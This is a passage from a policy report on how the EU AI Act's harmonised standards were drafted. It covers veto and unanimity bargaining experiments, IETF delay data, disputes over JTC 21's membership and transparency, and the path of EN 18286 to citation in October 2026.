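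In this experiment, the person amending the proposal was a member bargaining for a share. A consumer group that would otherwise be left out of a deal might benefit from the right to amend proposals. The experiment did not test how drafters behave when an outside official can rewrite their text.

### One member with a veto

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, studied committees in which one member could block any deal. Sung (2007), in *Experimental Economic Approaches on Trade Negotiations*, analysed the same data alongside other voting games. Groups of three students at Ohio State University divided a pot of $30, and a proposal needed two votes to pass. In the veto groups, one of those votes had to come from a particular member, who kept this power for the whole session. The pot shrank after each failed proposal, by 5 per cent in some sessions and 50 per cent in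 others. Each version had two sessions with 12 to 18 newcomers and a third session with people who had played before, and each session covered ten pots.

Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus. Delays were longest when a committee had a veto player and the pot shrank by only 5 per cent. Sung also studied groups in which two members had five votes each and the third had one, but any two could still pass a proposal. These groups took no longer to decide than groups with equal votes.

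Solving the model's equations gives a veto player an expected 84 per cent of the pot when delay costs 5 per cent, and 43 per cent when it costs half, so a veto is worth most to someone who loses little by waiting. In the laboratory, veto players gained from their power, but they got less than predicted and the others got more, even though the others were more willing to compromise.

This veto player is more like a powerful company whose objection the chair will not override than like a public authority. It wants part of the pot and sometimes writes the proposal. Sung's *Dissertation abstract* recommends limiting veto players' right to make proposals, because the two powers together give them too much. An authority that can only ratify or refuse is already limited in this way. The abstract also suggests enforceable deadlines to reduce delay.

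Experiments in which a committee divides a single pot may understate the value of a veto over time. Standards committees revise their standards, and the existing text usually stays in force until they agree on a new one. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* models a series of such decisions and predicts that the veto player eventually gets almost everything, though more slowly if it has less control over what the committee votes on.

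### Everyone with a veto

Unanimity gives every member a veto. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, compared it with majority rule using 48 students at Oxford, half under each rule. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by 10 per cent each time they failed to agree. The students played 15 times in changing groups. Everyone wrote a proposal and voted on all three, and one was then picked at random to count, so the researchers saw far more votes than in an ordinary game.

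Under majority rule, 87 per cent of opening proposals had enough votes to pass, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. Some of this gap arises because three people are less likely to agree than two, but individual students were also tougher under unanimity. They rejected offers of about 30 per cent of the pot, the level at which the theory expects a member to be indifferent, 64 per cent of the time under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. Rejection rates did not differ for offers above 31 per cent.

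Miller and Vanberg suggest that refusing is riskier under majority rule because the next proposer may leave you out, which can't happen under unanimity. The few students whose refusal held up a deal turned down an average of 28 per cent and were then offered 32 per cent of a pot that had shrunk by a tenth, so they gained almost nothing by waiting. Unanimity protected the weakest member. Almost every proposal under that rule gave each person at least 30 per cent, whereas in the last ten games under majority rule, 78 per cent of proposals gave one person nothing.

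The difference in pass rates is barely statistically significant, and the test probably overstates its significance by treating votes by the same students as independent. But Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, again found more delay under unanimity, in both small and large groups. Under either rule, larger groups failed to reach agreement more often than small ones.

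Delay can be worthwhile if what a committee is bargaining over may become more valuable. An accuracy test for medical software, for instance, might be much better after another year of research. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) studies this situation in the laboratory. In the underlying theory, committees that require unanimity wait when waiting is worthwhile, while majority-rule committees may settle too early. Agranov, who has run such experiments, explains in *When Unanimity Trumps Majority in Budget Committees* that people under majority rule rush to approve a small budget because they fear being left out of a later deal.

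Consensus in a standards committee lies somewhere between majority rule and unanimity. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) tested a mixture of the two, majority rule with veto power, and found that it made better use of what members knew than unanimity did. This kind of rule lets a member vote against a text without vetoing it. Their experiment is closer to safety work than the others in one way, because it tests how well a group pools its information and not just who gets the money.

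In the money games, no division is dangerous. If five students split $25 equally, the outcome is fair and affects nobody outside the room. But if a committee settles halfway between a strict and a lenient test for recruitment software, the compromise may let through most of the unfair systems, and the applicants those systems reject had no part in the deal. The laboratory evidence is therefore useful on delay and on who wins, but it can't show whether a veto or an amendment makes a standard safer. The students in Miller and Vanberg's experiment also could not talk to each other, whereas members of a working group may argue over a clause for months.

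### Commercial conflict at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The best evidence on delay in a real standards body comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that computers use to communicate over the internet. When it began in 1986, its participants were mainly academic and government researchers. As companies realised how much money the internet could make, the share of participants from private organisations rose from about 50 per cent in 1993 to over 80 per cent by 2001. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, used the IETF's public archives to examine whether this change slowed the work.

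An IETF working group needs "rough consensus", which requires the support of well over half the active participants, as judged by the group's chair. A steering group of about twenty people, mostly long-standing participants, then reviews the text. Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. Those that became standards took 774 days on average from the first version to the last.

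Simcoe measured commercial conflict with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net during the year before a draft arrived. The ratio measures the share of commercial organisations in a group, not how much they disagreed, but a group with many companies is more likely to be writing something that affects their products.

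Such a group might also be slow because its technology is difficult or its chair is busy. Simcoe therefore compared standards with other documents from IETF working groups, such as implementation guidelines and experimental proposals. The other documents go through the same publication process, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. A difficult technology should slow both kinds of document. If commercial participation slows only the standards, conflict over who will profit is a more likely cause.

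In the main estimate, each extra percentage point of commercial participation widened the gap between standards and the other documents by 7.8 days. Commercial participation in the working groups rose by 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. Simcoe also estimated the effect in other ways, and multiplying each result by 30 gives a range of implied delays.

| What Simcoe compared | Days per percentage point | Days for a 30-point rise |
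|---|---|---|
| Standards with all other published documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| Standards with other documents that had similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| As above, allowing for lasting differences between working groups | 5.4 | 162 |
| Standards with other documents, allowing for drafts that switched category | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards only | 4.2 | 126 |

The estimates run from about four months to a year, and the highest is the least precise. Of the 7.8 days, about 4.5 come from standards taking longer and 3.3 from the other documents getting faster. The full eight months is therefore right only if standards would also have become faster if companies had not been fighting over them.

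The effect was strongest for standards close to applications, where companies were building new products, and weaker for the older infrastructure underneath. Standards for AI products already on sale are probably more like the first group. Drafts with an academic or non-profit author also had a larger gap, by about five months in the main estimate. Simcoe argues that these authors have less to bargain with because they usually work on only one or two standards and can't offer a company a concession on another. A consumer group on an AI committee has the same disadvantage. However, the difference shrank to about three months and was no longer statistically significant once Simcoe accounted for differences between working groups.

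These findings fit Farrell and Simcoe's view that vested interests prolong a standards contest. In their model, reducing those interests can also encourage firms to improve their proposals before the contest starts, so speed is not the only reason to do it. The IETF data do not test this theoretical effect on proposals.

No public authority ratifies IETF standards, so Simcoe's results cannot show whether a veto would have made these delays shorter or longer. In Europe, the Commission takes further time to cite a standard after the committee finishes it. Companies at the IETF also had a strong reason to agree eventually, because their products had to work on the same network. The figures could therefore understate the delay over a safety standard that some companies would rather not have.

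### The difficulty of measuring weakness

Simcoe could count days from the dates on each draft, but had no comparable measure of quality. Earlier versions of the study used citations, and standards that took longer were cited more often in later work. Longer arguments might produce better standards, but it is equally possible that people argue longer over important standards and also cite them more.

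Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2007), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, compared the quality of standards across organisations. They found that better standards tended to come from bodies whose rules were friendlier to the companies sponsoring the technology. In their theory, companies choose where to take a technology, and a company with a good one can choose a friendly body without hurting its prospects. Quality in this sense has little to do with how much safety a standard requires.

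None of these studies measures the strictness of an AI standard. A researcher could start by comparing successive drafts of the same clause and recording when a threshold fell or "shall" became "should". Simcoe counted words such as "must" and "should", but only to work out which drafts their authors meant to become standards. A word count would miss a lenient number in a firmly worded clause. To catch that, the researcher would have to run the standard's tests on systems with known faults and see how many passed. To find out whether a public veto had made the standard stricter, the researcher would also need a similar committee without a veto for comparison.

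## Who takes part in writing AI standards, and whether the public can see it

Comparing successive drafts of a clause could show whether a committee is weakening an AI standard. Outsiders can't do this for the AI Act standards, because CEN and CENELEC keep JTC 21's working drafts, minutes and membership list on a closed online platform. Public debate has therefore mostly focused on a cruder measure, the number of committee members who work for industry, and two counts from early 2025 produced opposite results.

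### Two counts of one committee

For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory used public sources to count members of JTC 21. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added others whom colleagues' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) came from civil society. The remaining 29 fell outside these groups.

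The committee's task group on inclusiveness, led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), also launched a questionnaire for the committee's experts on 14 March 2025. It covered each expert's country, gender, past experience and the interest they represented, according to the June edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

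| | Count by Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | LinkedIn and other public web pages | Experts' answers |
| People covered | 143 | No public figure |
| Consultants | Added to the corporate total | No public explanation |
| Result | 55% from corporations and consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia and independents |

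The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory missed at least 58 people. Even with only 201 members, the share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the missing people were. A consultant looking for clients has more reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn than a civil servant does, so consultants may be overrepresented among the members the group found, although it saw no reason to assume that some members were more likely than others to advertise their role.

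The questionnaire is harder to assess because its results are on the closed platform, and the Commission gave the Ombudsman neither a percentage nor the number of respondents. Experts who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, which would make industry's share look smaller than it is.

Consultants may explain much of the contradiction. The campaign group counted them with the corporations, partly because they do not have to declare publicly whose interest they are paid to represent. In the questionnaire, a self-employed consultant might reasonably have answered "independent". If the 29 people outside the campaign group's main categories all worked outside industry, and just seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, the industry majority would disappear. Both counts could therefore describe much the same people fairly accurately.

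The Commission acknowledged in January 2025 that industry still made up the majority. The questionnaire went out only two months later, so a different way of counting seems a more likely explanation than a change in membership.

A person's employer is also only a rough guide to how strict a standard they want. The campaign group's corporate total includes people from DEKRA, a German inspection company that sells testing and so may well want standards to require more of it. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, is one of the groups the EU pays to broaden participation, but its members may prefer whichever standard is cheapest to comply with.

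### Why a few members can matter more than many

For *Bias baked in*, the campaign group also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards work. The sample is small, several interviewees were anonymous, and the group that chose them opposes corporate lobbying, so the interviews can't show how common a practice is. But the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke on the record, and membership lists that some national bodies publish support part of what the others said.

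Several interviewees described companies that appear in many national delegations at once. A company with offices in several countries can do this by joining the standards body in each. One expert recalled people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they had the same line manager. This matters because a chair judges consensus partly by how widely members support or oppose a text. A headcount would show seven corporate experts but not that they represented a single interest.

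The national committees matter even more for the final vote, since only national standards bodies can adopt a standard. The lists that Corporate Europe Observatory examined are better evidence on this than LinkedIn profiles:

- In France, industry made up more than half of the national AI committee, academics and researchers 18 per cent, and civil society 4 per cent.
- In the United Kingdom, which still takes part in European standards work, industry made up over half of the 89 members, and two members came from civil society.
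- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Under the rules, a head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed on. But they usually have time to help shape that position beforehand, and some choice over how firmly to defend it.

Most members do little of the drafting. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A single full-time expert can have more influence than a dozen who take part occasionally. This can also help groups with few members. SBS, for example, leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, three of the most important for the AI Act.

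Companies also have an advantage when drafting begins. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, explained that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions. A company can offer its internal policy as a first draft, and the closer the standard stays to it, the less the company has to change. International standards can give companies a similar advantage. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled texts from the international bodies ISO and IEC, where European civil society groups have no automatic right to take part.

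Wider participation seems to have affected the content of standards in one case, the definition of risk. An expert who worked at both levels told the campaign group that the ISO and IEC definition would have let companies weigh risks to people's rights against opportunity and profit. The expert said nobody challenged it internationally until the issue came up in JTC 21. The challenge also took time, as a dispute over using ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission found unsuitable, delayed work on quality management by more than a year. One expert's account is not enough to show that broader membership caused the change, especially as Commission officials were also pointing out that the definition did not match the law.

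Pressure to finish quickly can narrow participation again. CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The working groups would then see the texts for information and final comments. The November 2025 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that some experts objected to the changes, which also let some standards skip the final formal vote. The chair prepared a plan to address their concerns. Choosing experts who are already active saves time but favours organisations that could already afford to take part.

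### Public money without a vote

The EU officially recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in standards work, and helps pay their costs. The European Commission gave the Ombudsman these annual averages, which cover all the organisations' standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Interest | Average EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
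| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mainly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group and joins several others |

Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for work on everything from toys to machinery. The Commission's June 2025 evaluation of the standards regulation found that EU funding offset most of their costs, but that they still struggled with long procedures, the cost of attending, the standards bodies' governance and a shortage of people with the right skills.

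In the *Bias baked in* interviews, Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that taking part in meetings while consolidating everyone's feedback was a full-time job. Another expert from a non-profit organisation needed nine months just to get access to documents. Public grants may also leave out the national committees, which hold much of the voting power. ANEC used money from a private fund, the European AI & Society Fund, to launch a group of nine consumer professionals from eight countries and prepare them to join those committees.

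None of the four organisations has a vote on adopting a standard. Their experts can object in a working group, but once the text reaches the national bodies, an objection counts only if enough national bodies share it. At that stage, the four are in a similar position to the laboratory and consumer group in the bargaining example when the rest of the committee could overrule them.

In *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024), the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC distinguish between having access to a committee and taking part effectively. They want civil society groups to join national committees free of charge, with public funding, and recognised European groups to have the right to chair technical committees. They also want the Commission to be able to name further civil society groups in each standardisation request, which would give those groups free access if they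 contribute actively. These changes would help more people object to a weak clause but would not give them a vote.

### Who should decide how much bias is acceptable

The membership of a standards committee matters more when the law leaves major decisions to it. Suppose recruitment software shortlists 30 per cent of the men who apply and 24 per cent of equally qualified women. An engineer can measure that gap and estimate what it would cost to close it, but can't determine through engineering alone whether six percentage points is too much, or whether the test should compare shortlisting rates or the rate of mistakes in each group.

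The consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC argue that private standards bodies should not make such choices because they lack the democratic legitimacy and the expertise. The original proposal for the AI Act told developers to examine data for possible biases without defining bias, and asked for systems to be "sufficiently transparent" without explaining how much transparency was sufficient. If the law is vague, drafters have to interpret people's rights to write a test. The Commission's handbook on standards, however, maintains that a request gives drafters a technical role and no political power.

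They propose barring harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They would also have the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an existing Commission body, check whether a proposed law was precise enough before legislators relied on standards to support it.

*Standardised bias?* sets out a dilemma that other commentators have raised. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer these questions independently, but if they seek consensus among groups with conflicting interests, they may never reach it, because researchers still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. A committee can avoid the dilemma by prescribing a procedure instead of a result. Hallensleben told the campaign group that standards bodies tend to do this, and that it makes an outcome harder to enforce. Shrishak was concerned that a company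 could follow every required step to detect and address bias without removing the harm.

The Commission answered the complaint about industry's dominance by saying that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience. Companies are also the main users of the standards. The campaign group wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with expertise the committee needs.

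This is a good argument for having companies on the committee, since a test written without them might be impossible to run or easy to evade. It doesn't justify letting them decide how much unfairness is acceptable, or keeping their employees' affiliations secret. But legislators who are told to define bias precisely may fail to agree, which would delay the law or leave the question open anyway. Even Giorgi, who opposes leaving decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations, accepts that a law containing every technical detail would be more complex.

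Companies could explain what different limits would cost, and a public authority could choose between them. The Commission could make some of these choices in its request, but the 2025 request leaves most of them to the committee.

### What the public may read

The Ombudsman received the campaign group's complaint on 16 July 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

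The campaign group had already tried to obtain some of this under the EU's law on access to documents, which covers documents that an institution holds. In May 2025 it requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered in August that the responsible department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Its position was that CEN and CENELEC held these documents, not the Commission. But the Commission had said in January that members could read minutes on the closed platform after each meeting, and at least five of its officials had access to JTC 21's folders there. The group did not ask the Commission to review the refusal, so the Commission's reasoning was not tested.

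The membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so it would not have settled the argument about numbers anyway.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and pointed out that the drafters would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also asked to inspect the results of the Commission's interim reviews and a list of members' names and affiliations.

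Much of the legal disagreement concerned the Court of Justice's judgment of 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org*. Two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. Under the law on access to documents, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would harm commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. As in *James Elliott*, the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. It reasoned that the rule of law requires free access to the law, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

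In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission argued that this reasoning does not extend to drafts. A standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so drafts are not part of EU law, and neither are minutes, agendas or experts' contributions. The Commission therefore concluded that the judgment created no overriding public interest in disclosing these documents, and that it had to refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

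The argument about drafts is a sound reading of why the Court ordered disclosure, but the public may have other reasons to see a draft, such as finding out who is shaping a future rule while it can still change. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked her staff to find out from Commission officials, in a meeting, what legal means the officials had to make the process more open.

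Outsiders can read a draft at the public enquiry. The December edition of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that stakeholders in CEN and CENELEC's member countries can comment at that stage even if they don't belong to their national standards body. But outsiders can't see whether an earlier draft was stricter and, if so, who asked for the change and why.

CEN and CENELEC also use a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers, to keep people informed about JTC 21. But when participants use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal other members' identity or affiliation without consent. Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling copyrighted texts, so publishing every draft could cost them money. Publishing minutes might also make a company's expert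 less willing to concede a point in front of customers and competitors. Both objections are weak against publishing a list of participants' employers, which could leave out people's names and what they said.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also found that standards go through a "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. Her decision was about the Commission's procedures and doesn't establish that any particular AI standard is strict enough.

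Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, but the Commission has some leverage if it wants to follow them, because CEN and CENELEC receive EU funding. It could ask them to break down JTC 21's members by employer in their regular progress reports, listing consultants separately.

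## The European AI Act standards from 2021 to December 2026

JTC 21 has been slow. CEN and CENELEC founded the committee in June 2021, and by autumn 2026 it had finished one of the standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act. The Commission cited that standard in October 2026, after legislators had postponed the duties it supports. Commission officials attended the drafting, reviewed the drafts and rejected a ready-made international alternative, so there is some evidence of what their oversight changed in the texts and how much time it took.

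### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The AI Act was still a proposal when JTC 21 began work. The Commission's first request, in May 2023, covered the subjects of that proposal while Parliament and the member states were still changing it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the first deadline as April 2025. The final law appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, 14 months into the 23-month drafting period.

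The drafters missed the April deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the adopted law, and asked for the standards by 31 August. The committee had little chance of finishing in ten weeks, and some of the standards still lacked a working draft in December. Whether or not the Commission intended it, the second missed deadline met one of the conditions under which the Commission may write common specifications.

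At the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, ETUC reported in its December newsletter. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, but the committee seems to have lacked people with both the knowledge and the time to write the standards. The newsletter also included an appeal for more contributions to the standard on datasets.

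The EU programme StandICT.eu has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts on information technology standards, according to the European Commission, and its next call for applicants will focus on AI. That is roughly €8,000 per expert, which might cover travel and a few weeks' work but not a full-time engineer. The Commission also gives grants to CEN and CENELEC, which can use them to hire experts.

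The shortage of experts is a plausible explanation. Nobody had written detailed tests for human oversight or bias to support a law like the AI Act before, and the people best able to write them have well-paid work elsewhere. The explanation is also convenient for the Commission, because it draws attention away from the Commission's own timetable and comments on the drafts.

### Oversight of unfinished drafts

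The Commission had relied on outside consultants to assess standards for other product laws. It told the Ombudsman that standards commonly reached the end of the process with faults that led to rejection or further revision. For AI, it used its own staff instead. It had non-voting observers in JTC 21 and drew on technical specialists in the AI Office and on the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service.

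The most thorough early check was the February 2025 review of all the draft standards. Officials applied the checklist that the European Commission intends to use for its final assessment, so the drafters could see how their texts would have fared. The Commission described the main faults only in general terms: too little technical detail, poor fit between the standards, and problems of structure and scope.

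Lack of detail is the fault most closely related to weakness. If a clause requires the provider of recruitment software to log "significant events" without listing any, the provider decides what to record. Poor fit between standards can have a similar effect even when each clause looks reasonable. For example, two standards could together require no particular level of accuracy if the risk management standard leaves the level to the accuracy standard, and the accuracy standard requires the provider to choose a level that suits the risks it has found.

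The Commission did not mention any threshold that officials considered too low. They may have found none, or the drafts may have contained few thresholds to check.

The review took place two months before the first deadline, when the drafts should have been almost ready. They still had problems with basic structure, which suggests that the committee would have missed the deadline even if no official had commented.

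JTC 21 has a technical coherence forum to look for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms across its standards. The structure of the standards was still changing long after the review. In December 2025 a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but by July 2026 the committee had split it into three.

The Commission later intervened more directly on cybersecurity. It reviewed the working draft and listed the improvements needed before the standard could give a presumption of conformity. According to ETUC, the drafting team responded with a comprehensive rewrite, which it hoped to finish before Christmas 2025, with work on comments continuing until the end of January. The Commission made no formal decision, but its review worked much like a remand because the drafters received reasons and rewrote the text themselves.

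In Copenhagen the Commission also announced that it would assess every requested standard before public enquiry. This reduces the risk that CEN and CENELEC will publish a standard the Commission then has to refuse. But it also means the Commission may secure its most important changes before the public sees a draft. Readers of the enquiry version cannot tell which clauses officials asked for or what those clauses replaced.

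### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The effect of oversight is clearest in the quality management standard. European standards bodies generally prefer to adopt international standards where they can, and adopting ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, would have spared JTC 21 from writing a new text. But according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office signalled in May 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the AI Act as adopted.

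The Commission's main objection concerned the meaning of "risk". International management standards generally treat risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the management standards' definition, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants may weigh the chance of unfair rankings against the chance of winning new customers. Under the Act's definition, an unfair rejection counts as harm to the applicant even if the company loses nothing.

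The two management systems also differ in purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage its use of AI, whereas Article 17 requires a provider to have a system that ensures compliance with the Act. The British standards body BSI (2026) compared the two for a webinar. The table lists its findings beside the relevant headings in the public enquiry draft of the new European standard, EN 18286.

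| What Article 17 needs | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers, according to BSI | Heading in the EN 18286 draft |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for legal compliance | Nothing | Strategy for regulatory compliance |
| Design checks and testing for each AI system | Requirements for processes, with controls the company can select | Inception, design and development; verification and validation |
| Data management | Controls the company can select | Data management |
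| Monitoring after a system is on the market | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Post-market monitoring |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | Reporting serious incidents |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Communication |

BSI sells standards and related services, so it benefits if companies believe they need a second standard. But several of the gaps are simple omissions from ISO/IEC 42001. A company could follow that standard in full and still have no procedure for telling the authorities that its medical software had injured someone.

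The Commission therefore prevented the use of a standard that would have been too weak for this law. It did so without a formal veto because JTC 21 had not yet submitted anything for citation. This led to the delay of a year or more that one expert described to Corporate Europe Observatory.

JTC 21 has continued to handle ISO/IEC 42001 separately. In an enquiry from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, national bodies considered adopting it unchanged as a European standard. Adoption would not make it a harmonised standard for Article 17, which may confuse companies that assume any European AI standard gives them the Act's legal benefit.

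### The exceptional measures of October 2025

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the technical committees, met from 14 to 16 October 2025, six weeks after the second missed deadline. They adopted exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The measures shortened the usual sequence of drafting, enquiry, revision and formal vote. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. After a positive enquiry, a standard could be published directly, without a formal vote, and the comments would be held for its next version.

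Deferring comments could save months, but it could also leave known flaws in a published standard. Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a bias test for recruitment software ignores disabled applicants. Under the normal procedure, the drafters must deal with the comment before the final vote, and national bodies can vote against the text if they find the answer inadequate. Under the shortcut, if enough national bodies have already approved the draft, the gap stays in the published standard until it is revised. Only the Commission could then stop the standard from gaining legal effect.

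The smaller drafting group could make standards either stricter or weaker. Those outside it have fewer chances to influence the wording, whether they are a company holding out for softer wording or a trade union that wants a stricter clause. The result depends on who is in the group and how much the working groups can change its drafts afterwards.

ETUC reported in November that some of the committee's experts had objected. CEN-CENELEC defended the package as an exceptional and temporary response to urgent demand. They said that the working groups would still receive each draft for final comments and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. They also said that they had consulted the EU-funded groups for small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. JTC 21, they added, would start preparing the next version immediately after publication.

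The enquiry remains open, so people can still read the draft and object, but the drafters no longer have to act on an objection before publication. The charge of lost influence is therefore stronger than the charge of secrecy. The funded groups were consulted, but that does not mean they agreed. The Commission had earlier pressed for standards it could accept. In Copenhagen it also supported the measures, which left less room for objections, because it needed the standards soon.

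### EN 18286 from enquiry to citation

EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first of the requested texts to reach public enquiry. The draft is dated October 2025, and the enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced its June approval. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July, about 38 months after the Commission's first request.

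The presumption of conformity, the main legal benefit of following EN 18286, took effect only on 14 October 2026, through the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Companies that followed the published standard during the summer did not yet have it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records the October date and gives 12 July as the date of adoption. The European Parliament's timeline also shows the citation in October.

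It is less certain whether EN 18286 skipped the formal vote. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the standard at the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval", which ended on 11 June 2026. Taken literally, the label means that the national bodies voted, but a catalogue might also use it for an approval without a second ballot. The entry gives 2 December 2026 as the due date for that stage, so the approval came almost six months early.

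Other details make a vote more likely. Twenty weeks passed between the end of the enquiry and the approval, a long time if the drafters had deferred all the comments. The description of the standard's scope also changed after the enquiry draft, which covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The later description omits improvement and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk AI. The drafters therefore seem to have revised the text after the enquiry, as they would before a normal vote. However, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which announced the publication, does not mention a vote, so these details do not prove that one took place.

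### The standards still in development

On 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was the only cited standard for the AI Act, and the European Parliament's timeline listed the rest as still in development. The table shows JTC 21's plans for them as of December 2025. The draft numbers come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's public standards website.

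| Subject | Draft | Plan in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Finish the draft by mid-December |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, now in three parts | Begin the enquiry on 23 January 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Rewrite before Christmas, then resolve comments by the end of January |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Produce a working draft by early 2026 |
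| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Produce a working draft by early 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Begin the enquiry by February 2026 |

The plan also included a draft on accuracy and robustness, then the second part of prEN 18229, with an enquiry from 11 February 2026. By July the transparency standard had that number, and Luxembourg's list of major projects no longer included a general standard on accuracy and robustness. It did include a narrower draft on testing the accuracy of computer vision.

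The delay to prEN 18228 matters most because risk management affects so much of the other work. For example, the enquiry draft of EN 18286 refers readers to an annex of prEN 18228 for more on fundamental rights. In late 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* said the enquiry on risk management was expected to follow soon. But the working group was still dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the text and reviewing which organisations the standard should apply to. To save time, it had already set aside material for a catalogue of risks, which it planned to develop separately in 2026.

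Little time remains to finish the standards before the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. At that pace, a draft that entered public enquiry in December 2026 would be cited around the date when companies first had to comply, leaving them no time to redesign a product or repeat a test.

Manufacturers who want to keep the option of checking their own products need the full set of standards, or common specifications in its place, not just EN 18286. This gives some companies a good reason to help finish the other standards, but not to make them strict.

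### How late standards helped to postpone the law

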